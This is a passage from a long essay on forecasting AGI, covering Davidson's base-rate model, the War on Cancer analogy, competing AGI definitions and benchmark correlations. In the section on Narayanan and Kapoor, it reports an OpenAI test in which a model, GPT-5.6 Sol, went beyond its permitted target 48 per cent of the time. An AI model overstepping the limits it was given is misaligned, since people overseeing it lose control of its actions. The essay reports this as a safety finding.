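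The 8 per cent is an old forecast. Its evidence stops at the end of 2020, and by design it ignores what AI systems can do. Even then, according to Davidson, expert surveys and a forecast based on computing power gave higher probabilities for the coming decades. His method is still useful here because it shows how a past project changes a forecast, and by how much.

### Four reference classes

The most important number in the model is the first-year chance, *f*. This is the probability, judged before anyone has tried, that the first year of work will succeed. Davidson used four reference classes to choose it.

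| Reference class | What it suggests for *f* | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | Most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Other high-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
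| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The second class has only two members, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. The third is a check on consistency, since a forecaster who gave every ambitious project of 2020 a high chance of success would predict more breakthroughs than normally occur in a decade. The conjectures have the best data but probably resemble AGI least. Davidson chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and called all four arguments fairly weak.

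A cure for cancer would belong in the first class. A supplement to the report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, calls a technology feasible if many experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable share think it may be possible within decades. In 1971 Sidney Farber thought a cure was close, while McKenzie's paper for Congress treated the question as open. AI researchers were similarly divided when Davidson wrote.

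Davidson lists 11 past technologies for this class, with a median completion time of 75 years. He names medicine among the fields with a strong record, and his shorter summary gives the example of treating infection. Treatments were primitive in 1900, and by 1962 most of the classes of antibiotic in use today had reached the market. That gives a duration of 62 years, but only because the endpoint is the arrival of the drugs. Infections still kill people, so a forecaster who asked when medicine had conquered infection would have as much trouble finding a date as with cancer.

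Davidson admits that there is "clearly a selection bias" in his examples, because he chose them from among the successes. Kahneman's curriculum team would have introduced the same bias if it had remembered only finished textbooks. Davidson's cautious estimate of 1/300 is partly meant to correct for this. His list lacks large, well-funded projects that have not reached their goals, which is a good reason to include cancer.

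### The formula for a single goal

Davidson started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events we know nothing about except how often they have happened. Applied to AGI, it gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and 91 per cent within ten years, which is absurdly high for an ambitious research project. Davidson kept the structure of the rule but let the forecaster choose *f*, the chance of success in the first year.

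The base-rate forecast treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI. Each year without AGI is a reason to think the chance is lower than it seemed. In the standard setting, if the estimated chance is 1/300 in the first year, it falls to 1/301 in the second if the first fails, 1/302 in the third if the second also fails, and so on.

To get the chance of success within *N* years, it is easiest to work out the chance that every year fails. Write *m* for 1/*f*. The first year fails with probability (*m* − 1)/*m*, the second with probability *m*/(*m* + 1), and the third with probability (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2). When we multiply these together, each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. What remains is

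chance that all *N* years fail = (*m* − 1)/(*m* + *N* − 1),

and therefore

chance of success within *N* years = *N*/(*N* + 1/*f* − 1).

Under the formula, the chance of success reaches 50 per cent after 1/*f* − 1 years. If *f* is 1/300, that takes 299 years, and the chance within a century is 100/399, or 25 per cent.

By the end of 2020, AI researchers had gone 64 years without achieving AGI, counting from the end of 1956. The chance of achieving it in 2021 was therefore 1/364. Applying the formula again from the end of 2020 gives a chance of 16/(16 + 363), or 4.2 per cent, for the 16 years from 2021 to 2036.

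The selection bias makes a big difference to this figure. If a forecaster used the median of 75 years without correcting for this bias, *f* would be 1/76 and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 16/155, about 10 per cent. Davidson's preferred *f* implies a median about four times as long.

The figure rises from 4 to 8 per cent when Davidson allows for how fast AI research was growing. The number of researchers in a typical field grows by about 4 per cent a year, but in AI it seemed to be growing by 11 per cent, so he counted each year as more than one trial. Counting increases in computing power instead gave 15 per cent. His final figure combines all three versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible and less weight on versions that had made AGI by 2020 more likely.

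A commenter in the forum thread *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* suspected that the method counts the same failures twice. We know AGI is highly ambitious partly because 65 years of work have not produced it. If that knowledge lowers *f*, and the 65 failed years then lower the forecast again, AGI looks harder than the evidence warrants. The worry is reasonable, but it does not apply to all the evidence behind *f*. Someone in 1956 could have known from other fields that ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first few years. Sceptics likewise said in 1971, before the programme had missed any deadline, that cancer was many diseases, so a forecaster could have started with a low *f* for cancer.

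### When the goal has several parts

Davidson also considered the possibility that AGI is a conjunctive goal. He gave four definitions that would make it one:

- **Mass automation:** AI can do the work of drivers, teachers, consultants and so on.
- **Subfields of AI:** AI reaches human level in vision, language, planning, social skills and others.
- **Prerequisites:** AI has good exploration, planning at several levels, good memory and the ability to learn from few examples.
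- **Cognitive tasks:** AI has human abilities in virtually all cognitive domains.

Under any of these definitions, one advance could deliver all the parts together, and the single-goal formula would then still be correct. Davidson argues for a model with several parts on the grounds that at least two of the parts are probably close to independent.

Suppose a goal has two independent parts, each with a 50 per cent chance of success within 100 years. By the formula, *f* is 1/101 for each part. The chance that researchers complete both within 100 years is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, which matches the chance for a single goal with *f* at 1/300.

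| Chance of success within | Single goal | Two independent parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.33% | 0.01% |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 64 years (end of 2020) | 17.6% | 15.2% |
| 80 years (end of 2036) | 21.1% | 19.8% |
| 100 years | 25% | 25% |

Each figure in the last column is the square of the chance for one part, so the entry for 2020 is (64/164)² and the entry for 2036 is (80/180)². Given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, the chance that it arrives by 2036 is

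(0.1975 − 0.1523)/(1 − 0.1523) = 0.053,

or 5.3 per cent. Davidson reports 5.4 per cent because he rounds *f* for each part to 1/100.

The chance of success by 2036 rises from 4.2 per cent for a single goal to 6.9 per cent for a goal with 100 parts, because Davidson holds the chance of success over 100 years fixed at about 25 per cent. Even a goal with two parts is very unlikely to be achieved in the first few years, so more of that 25 per cent has to come later, including between 2021 and 2036.

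Whether the total should stay fixed is debatable. Davidson defends keeping it fixed by arguing that the historical projects behind his estimate probably had many parts too, and that he had already set *f* low because he thought AGI had especially many. A forecaster who had not allowed for this should lower the total. If *f* is 1/300 and each of the two parts is as hard as the whole goal was before, the chance of reaching both in 100 years drops to 6 per cent and the chance by 2036 to 1.4 per cent.

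The result also assumes that we don't know how many parts remain. In the two-part example, if researchers had reached one part by 2020, the chance of finishing by 2036 would be 16/180, or 8.9 per cent. If they had reached neither, the chance would be the square of that, 0.8 per cent. The 5.3 per cent is an average of these two cases, weighted by how likely each is. Davidson deliberately avoided judging how much of AGI was already done. There is less need to avoid that judgement with cancer, because the death rates show which types have hardly improved.

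Independence is a strong assumption, as Davidson acknowledges with an extreme example. If a goal had 1,000 independent parts and researchers had finished 997, those successes would not affect the model's forecast for the last three. The only evidence the model would use for each of the three is that decades of work had not finished it.

### Five ways to enter the War on Cancer

Suppose a forecaster initially considers Davidson's optimistic rate, *f* = 1/50, and his cautious one, *f* = 1/300, equally likely. The 64 years without AGI raise the weight on the cautious rate to about 66 per cent. Averaging the two forecasts for AGI by 2036, 12.4 and 4.2 per cent, with these weights gives 7.0 per cent. The effect of adding a line for cancer is the change in that figure.

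The calculations below assume that the same *f* applies to cancer and AGI. A forecaster who thinks the two projects are only loosely alike should expect smaller changes than these calculations give.

A forecaster could enter the case as **failed in 1976**, when the campaigners' deadline passed without success. That would be correct in a record of how often projects meet their deadlines. But work continued after 1976, so in a record of how long projects take, the entry shows only that cancer needed more than about five years. That was already likely, since the chance of success within five years was 9 per cent at the faster rate and under 2 per cent at the slower one, so the entry lowers the AGI forecast only from 7.0 to 6.9 per cent. The formula is a much better guide to the deadline itself, since even Davidson's optimistic rate gave the campaigners less than one chance in ten of meeting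 it.

If the goal is to make cancer almost nonexistent, researchers have worked on it since 1971 without reaching it, so the case is censored at 55 years. The formula gives a 47 per cent chance (49/104) of 55 years without success when *f* is 1/50, and an 84 per cent chance (299/354) when *f* is 1/300. The case therefore favours the slower rate by only 1.8 to 1, and the AGI forecast falls to 6.1 per cent.

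The War on Cancer is only weak evidence about how long AGI might take, because even at the faster rate, almost half of all such projects would still be unfinished after 55 years. Counting from the National Cancer Institute's founding in 1937 raises the ratio only to 2.2 to 1.

Calendar years are a fair unit for measuring cancer research, because the Institute's budget grew by roughly 3 per cent a year in real terms between 1971 and 2019, a little below the growth in researchers that Davidson treats as typical. AI research was growing much faster, so if effort matters, 55 years of cancer research correspond to fewer years of AI research.

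The overall death rate from cancer fell below its 1971 level in about 2000. A forecaster who counts that as success can enter the War on Cancer as a project completed in 29 years. The chance of 28 years of failure followed by success in the 29th is 0.82 per cent at the faster rate and 0.28 per cent at the slower one. The entry favours the faster rate by 2.9 to 1 and raises the AGI forecast to 9.2 per cent.

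So the cancer case can move the forecast in either direction, and the choice of threshold moves it more than 55 years of waiting did. Few people would say that medicine conquered cancer in 2000, but a more demanding threshold, such as halving the death rate, has not yet been met.

The forecaster could enter the 15 leading cancers of 1971 separately, rather than as a single case, and record the progress made against each by 2019. Each cancer has a 49 per cent chance of passing a given test within those 48 years at the faster rate, and a 14 per cent chance at the slower rate. If the 15 results were independent evidence, the forecaster could multiply their probabilities.

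| Test for each cancer | Passed by 2019 | Odds if all 15 were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate below its 1971 level | 12 of 15 | About 885,000 to 1 for the faster rate |
| Death rate halved | 4 of 15 | 2.2 to 1 for the slower rate |
| Death rate down by 90 per cent | 0 of 15 | About 3,000 to 1 for the slower rate |

One medical programme can't justify odds of 885,000 to 1 on a question about AGI. The multiplication that produced those odds is wrong because the 15 results have causes in common. The decline in smoking, for example, helps to explain the results for lung, mouth and bladder cancer. The cancers also shared a research budget, hospitals, scanners and some drugs. If a single cause had moved all 15 results together, they would count as one entry, and the odds in the first row would be 3.6 to 1.

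The true odds are somewhere in between, but finding them would require estimating how strongly the cancers are correlated. The number of entries also depends partly on how cancers are classified. Dividing lung cancer by mutation would add several entries without any new patients or discoveries. And adding 15 cancers to Davidson's 11 technologies would turn a base rate for ambitious technology into mostly a base rate for cancer.

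Splitting the cancer case into separate entries also changes the question. Separate entries show how long it takes to make progress against *one* cancer, but a goal that requires all its parts isn't met until the slowest part is done. In the invented example of 15 diseases, the slowest cure came long after the typical one. Splitting is more useful for estimating how far apart in time the parts of a goal can be completed, and the correlations between them belong in that estimate.

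A forecaster may decide to leave the War on Cancer out of a list of project durations because it has no agreed test of completion. The AGI forecast then stays at 7.0 per cent. This avoids false precision, but it makes the selection bias worse if people also tend to reach goals with clear tests of completion sooner. The rule is also hard to apply consistently, because a forecaster who excludes cancer as too vague has to explain why AGI is definite enough to forecast.

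Of the five entries, the censored one seems best for someone who wants to know about complete success, as long as the forecaster states the test for it. The threshold entry is just as legitimate for someone who would also count AGI as achieved at a similarly modest level. It would be a mistake to use different standards for the two, for example by calling the war on cancer unfinished because some patients still die but AGI finished when AI can do most tasks.

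### If AGI comes in degrees

All of these calculations treat each year as a trial that either produces AGI or does not. Critics object that AI systems improve gradually, that each year's research builds on the last, and that there may be degrees of AGI instead of a single moment of arrival. It is hard to say what a "first trial" was in 1957, or how anyone would have recognised a success.

Davidson agrees that research is not a series of independent trials and offers three replies. A forecaster who thinks AGI was impossible in the first ten years can start counting in 1966. Someone who wants a more realistic picture can use the model with several parts, or a version in which researchers must complete the parts in order. With ten parts in order, the yearly chance of AGI starts far below that of the simple model, overtakes it after about 50 years, and then stays within a factor of two of it.

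Davidson's third reply is that a forecaster can use the formula without believing in the trials, because it amounts to a way of spreading probability over possible dates. He expects any other reasonable spread to change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two, provided it is based on the same assumptions about how hard AGI is, how much to learn from failure and how fast the research will grow. He concedes that this argument is not conclusive.

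These replies work fairly well against the complaint that progress is gradual. A building also goes up gradually, but one can still forecast the day it opens. The replies do less to answer the complaint about degrees, because the model requires an input for each year stating whether AGI exists. Two people who disagree about that would enter different data, and changing the curve would not settle their disagreement.

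Another weakness Davidson lists is that the method hardly responds to small changes in the definition of AGI. The forecaster chooses *f* by comparing AGI with broad classes of technology, and a slightly harder version of AGI would belong to the same classes. For cancer, changing the definition can move the date of success by more than a century. A forecaster who chose *f* by thinking about "conquering cancer" in general would give the same date for halving the death rate as for nearly eliminating it.

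## How AGI came to be defined by parts, and who says it has arrived

The date of AGI could depend just as heavily on the definition. Some people argue that nobody can predict the date yet under any definition, because nobody can see the whole problem until researchers have solved much of it. They compare AGI with cancer, where each advance exposed another problem, so the remaining work seemed to grow even as treatment improved.

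Driverless cars are another example. Engineers can't learn how a car copes with windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and it has to drive a great many miles before it meets fire hoses or people who put traffic cones on its bonnet to confuse it. In 2023 one driverless taxi entered a construction area and stopped in wet concrete.

Chess is the usual example in AI. Programs came to play it well by searching through possible moves, a method that is little use for writing a letter. Many early researchers had assumed that a machine would have to think to play well, since the only good players they knew were people. Language models later passed exams that had seemed to require reasoning, and critics concluded that vast knowledge and some shallow reasoning had been enough. Enthusiasts complain that sceptics keep changing the goal, and sceptics reply that they understand it better after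 each success.

This is a good reason to distrust a forecast that counts only the visible parts of the problem. But it doesn't show how many parts are hidden, and the hidden ones may not be hard. In 2023 a sceptic could object that language models managed only short, self-contained tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI credited its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The comparison with cancer is also weaker than it looks, because people can add a part to AGI just by deciding that the term should cover it, whereas *EGFR* and *ALK* lung cancers existed before anyone could tell them apart.

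### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that AGI will arrive on an identifiable date, but for different reasons. In 2025 they argued on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that AGI "is not a milestone". They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a clear milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and the bomb changed the world at once. They do not expect AGI to be as easy to recognize or to have such immediate effects.

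Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument about capability with o3, a model OpenAI had just released that could search the web and use other software as it reasoned. They imagine a much better version with the same design, which would win at chess by downloading a chess program. It might outperform people at enough tasks to meet some definitions of AGI, yet it could not learn a new skill from experience unless its makers retrained it. The economist Tyler Cowen thought o3 itself was AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people disagree because they are thinking of different kinds of work, and AI is much closer to being useful in some than in others.

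The economic argument is that a technology changes the economy only as people adopt it. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread because firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, however capable it becomes. The history supports them, but an AI that could redesign a firm's work might help with its own adoption more than those technologies could. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that they could be wrong about whether AI can speed up AI research without limit.

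On risk, they separate capability, what a system can do, from power, what people allow it to do. A very capable system need not be dangerous if people supervise it, so they see no level of capability at which humans must lose control. This works only if the limits hold. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond the target they had permission to work on when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. The more capable model did not overstep more in that comparison, but the result for Sol shows that designers cannot assume a system will stay within the power they give it.

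Narayanan and Kapoor find a flaw in each way of defining AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it by its effect on the world, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody can test that in a laboratory, because it depends on what society lets AI do. For example, an AI could not fully replace medical researchers unless people allowed it to experiment on patients. Other definitions require a system to understand and reason as humans do, which is hard to observe. The most common definitions use test scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful.

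They conclude that people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect. People could still date its arrival, but a government that funded a "Manhattan Project for AGI" would have no way of knowing when to stop.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Early definitions of AGI did not list its parts. In Alan Turing's test of 1950, a judge tried to tell a machine from a person through conversation. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term "AGI" in 1997, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Legg meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, but he did not specify which tasks or which people.

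*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions and proposes a scale instead of a single endpoint. The scale rates a system by its performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and by its generality, meaning how many tasks it does that well. To reach a level as a general system, a system must perform at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The last column shows where the paper places other people's definitions.

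| Level | Performance on most tasks | Definitions of AGI that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg, Shanahan, Suleyman |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | – |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | – |

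Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's best chatbots were already AGI, because they could discuss almost any subject. Morris and colleagues agreed that the chatbots were general but rated them only Level 1, since they were unreliable at mathematics and facts. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), systems from around 2024 had still not passed that level. So someone who used "AGI" to mean Level 1 could say it arrived in 2023, while someone who used the definition in OpenAI's charter was still waiting for Level 4.

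Morris and colleagues chose rules that make the levels easier to apply. They judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, and don't require it to have a body. They also count abilities that no one has put to use, so a law that keeps AI out of a job would not delay AGI. This removes one of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to OpenAI's definition, though evaluators would still have to test whether a system could do the job.

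The scale requires a system to perform well on only "most" tasks, so it could be hopeless at a minority of them and still count as Competent AGI. Google DeepMind's newer framework is stricter. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, divide intelligence into ten faculties and write that a system behind humans in even one of them cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They would compare each system with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report a profile of ten results instead of a single score. The profiles they published were for hypothetical systems, because good tests did not yet exist for several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition.

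### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a single score, from 0 to 100 per cent. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of parts comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which mental abilities tend to go together in people across many different tests. One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and built ten domains from the rest.

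Each domain is worth 10 points. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
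| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total is more than double GPT-4's, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Most people find these tests easy. A user might ask the system about something from the day before, such as the ending of a draft novel they discussed or the name of someone it met. Developers partly compensate by letting a model read very long texts at once, so that it can work from a record of what has happened. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it fails when a job needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

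Adding up the points hides this kind of gap. A system with full marks in nine domains and none for storing memories would score 90 per cent. So would a system with 9 points in every domain, but an employer who wanted a system to learn a job would find the second much more useful. Hendrycks and colleagues use the first system to show how their total could mislead, and recommend publishing the score for each domain. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent.

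*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the ten-domain score is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean would expose the gap, because it multiplies the ten results and takes the tenth root, so a zero in any domain makes the whole score zero. By that measure GPT-5 scores 0 instead of 57. But a single point for storing memories would raise its score from 0 to 49, which exaggerates the improvement, so neither average can show both how much a system can do and what it still lacks.

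The weights within each domain are also a matter of judgement. Calculus is worth 2 points and planning only 1, although many jobs need planning and few need calculus. Full marks would require mastery of everything tested, which many well-educated adults don't have.

The list has one advantage over definitions that people write after seeing a new model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that psychologists had settled the ten-part structure in advance, so nobody can declare success by picking the domains in which a system happens to excel. But researchers still don't agree on the parts. Burnell and colleagues also list ten, but theirs include attention and social cognition, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not list separately, and have no separate entry for mathematics.

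In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, so readers can infer little from them about the models of 2026. When they published the scores, they thought a model was unlikely to reach 100 per cent within a year.

### How the wording changes the date

Forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

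The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap therefore seems to come from how people think about the two questions, perhaps because "occupation" brings to mind a whole job, with its responsibilities and exceptions. The answers were also unstable, since the corresponding dates in the previous year's survey were 2060 and 2164.

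Metaculus, a forecasting website, tries to avoid this problem by specifying its tests. One of its questions is when a "weakly general" AI will arrive. To qualify, a single system must pass a form of the Turing test, answer puzzles about what pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Another question, on the first "general" AI, has a longer and more adversarial Turing test, exams in many subjects, and programming problems. The system must also assemble a detailed model car from the instructions.

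Forecasters on the site have generally expected the second system several years after the first. The model car could account for part of that delay. Google DeepMind's definition excludes it because it is a physical task. A precise test makes it possible to settle a forecast, but someone who wants to know when AI can do most office work might not care about the car or the video game.

### AGI in a contract

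OpenAI's claim to have built AGI would have had consequences for Microsoft under their contract, although Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that such a claim by a company would have no implications for businesses. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for rights that included the use of its technology, but those rights originally did not extend to AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached that loosely defined goal, so Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's most valuable technology when the board made that decision.

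The companies reportedly also considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Anyone could, in principle, check whether a system had met that test, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that profit doesn't measure intelligence, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms that required a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032, including models built after AGI. The end of those rights had previously depended on AGI being reached, which the companies might have disputed.

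### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the launch as the start of the "AGI era", according to Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems, which gave him a commercial reason to make the claim. The post was his second such announcement of the year, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports.

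Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had co-written a definition of AGI with Hendrycks, but Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses him of instead using ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

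Much of the debate was about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the aim and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. Before Astra, the best models scored about 1 per cent, according to Forrester. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports its results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games.

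| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The two harnesses differ mainly in what Astra can remember. With the standard one, it can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations. OpenAI announced the 99.9 per cent figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the company declared an AGI era based on that figure, and adds that OpenAI revised five other published results after the launch.

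Which score is fairer depends on the question being asked. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. But human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so it seems reasonable to let Astra do so too. Six months before the launch, Burnell and colleagues had recommended testing a system together with its built-in tools. They admitted that a model's measured intelligence would then depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

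The higher score is impressive because Astra, with the second harness and maximum effort, needed fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. It called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover only some of those skills.

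Forrester, a research and consulting company, reached the opposite verdict using criteria it had written in August 2025. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages, the first between 2026 and 2030, and looked for the ability to learn, collaborate and build tools. Astra built its own tools during the games. It also learned within a session but lost what it had learned when the session ended. Forrester found Astra weak at collaborating but still called it "barely competent" AGI.

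Forrester wrote the criteria down a year in advance, which makes it hard to argue that they were fitted to Astra. But the criteria are lenient, because a first-stage system only has to work effectively in one domain under close supervision. Many people would not call that general.

### A vague boundary and a rough date

A forecaster can accept most of this and still ask roughly when AGI will arrive. In many countries, the internet became part of ordinary life around the turn of the century, and that estimate is useful even though nobody can name the exact day. Likewise, a range of dates for AGI may be enough for someone planning a career or drafting a law.

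This reply works best if the definitions give dates close together. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 on the ten-domain test and came out 29 months later, a gain of about a point a month. If the total kept rising at that pace, it would reach 90 per cent in about April 2028 and 100 per cent some ten months later. Two people who disagreed about which score to call AGI would then give dates less than a year apart, whereas the dates for halving cancer deaths and for nearly eliminating them were more than a century apart.

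But two models are very little evidence for a trend, and the total cannot keep rising at that pace unless the weak domains improve. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so it cannot gain more points there. Scores for storing memories, retrieving them and speed did not improve between the two models. If each domain's trend continued, the total would never reach 90 per cent, because those three would together remain 23 points short of full marks. A breakthrough in memory could change that quickly, but the scores cannot be used to predict when one might come.

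The claims that AGI has already arrived were made within a few years of each other. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made theirs in 2023, Cowen in 2025, and Huang and Forrester in 2026. But these claims apply only to the more lenient definitions. Anyone who requires human-level performance in every domain has to estimate when the slowest domain will reach it, which depends on whether progress in the other domains tends to carry over to that one.

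## Whether AI capabilities advance together or one by one

Progress carries over between AI skills much more than it does between cancers, and this is the best reason to doubt that developing AGI resembles curing cancer. A cure for childhood leukaemia doesn't help patients with pancreatic cancer, and even checkpoint drugs carry over only partly from one cancer to another. But when an AI company trains a new large model, that one model is usually better than its predecessor at many things. When Google released Gemini 3, for example, it published a table showing the model ahead of its rivals on nineteen tests.

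AI can also do some of the research that improves AI. Curing leukaemia gave medical researchers useful experience but didn't add to their number, whereas a company can use a better model to help develop the next one. If progress on one capability carries over to others and also speeds up further research, the parts of AGI could arrive close together, as if one discovery had cured all fifteen diseases in the earlier example.

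### A common factor in the test scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to these correlations, not simply to the number of things a person can do. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI models' test scores.

Researchers often use **principal component analysis**. They make a grid with a row for each model and a column for each test. A computer gives each test a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores to get one number, choosing the weights so that this number accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum, unrelated to the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. If scores on eight tests were unrelated, the best single number would account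 for only about an eighth of the variation.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied the method to 77 open language models from 21 families. The eight benchmarks it names cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and the ability to work in several languages. One number accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in scores, and three numbers for about 97 per cent. The first was roughly an average of all the scores, and the other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming. Within each family, the average rose steadily as developers used more computing power. Ruan and colleagues also predicted from weaker models how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks with many steps.

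Those models and tests date from 2024 or earlier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has since combined 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes the data behind the index and finds that the main component accounts for about half of the variation in scores, with every benchmark weighted positively. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

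The next component was barely distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer or doing office tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as that of Claude, Anthropic's model. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

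The fall from 80 per cent to half doesn't show that AI has become less general. Ruan and colleagues used models of widely varying size, and large models beat small ones at nearly everything. Epoch's tests were also newer and more varied. But few models had scores on every test, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from similar models, which may make the scores look more alike than they are.

Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both tests. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A good score on a mathematics test therefore predicts a good score on a coding test almost as well as it predicts a good score on another mathematics test.

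Part of this agreement comes from the passage of time, as Epoch warns. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so tests that include both will tend to rank models alike. The same effect can appear in cancer statistics. Death rates from stomach and colorectal cancer are strongly correlated after 1971 because both fell steeply, though for different reasons.

Epoch's analyst describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so improving it improves every skill. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, but customers want all of the skills and developers have the money to work on them all. AI has looked like both at different times. AlphaGo could beat any human at Go but could do nothing else, whereas early language models learned from ordinary web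 text and outperformed systems that specialists had built for particular tasks.

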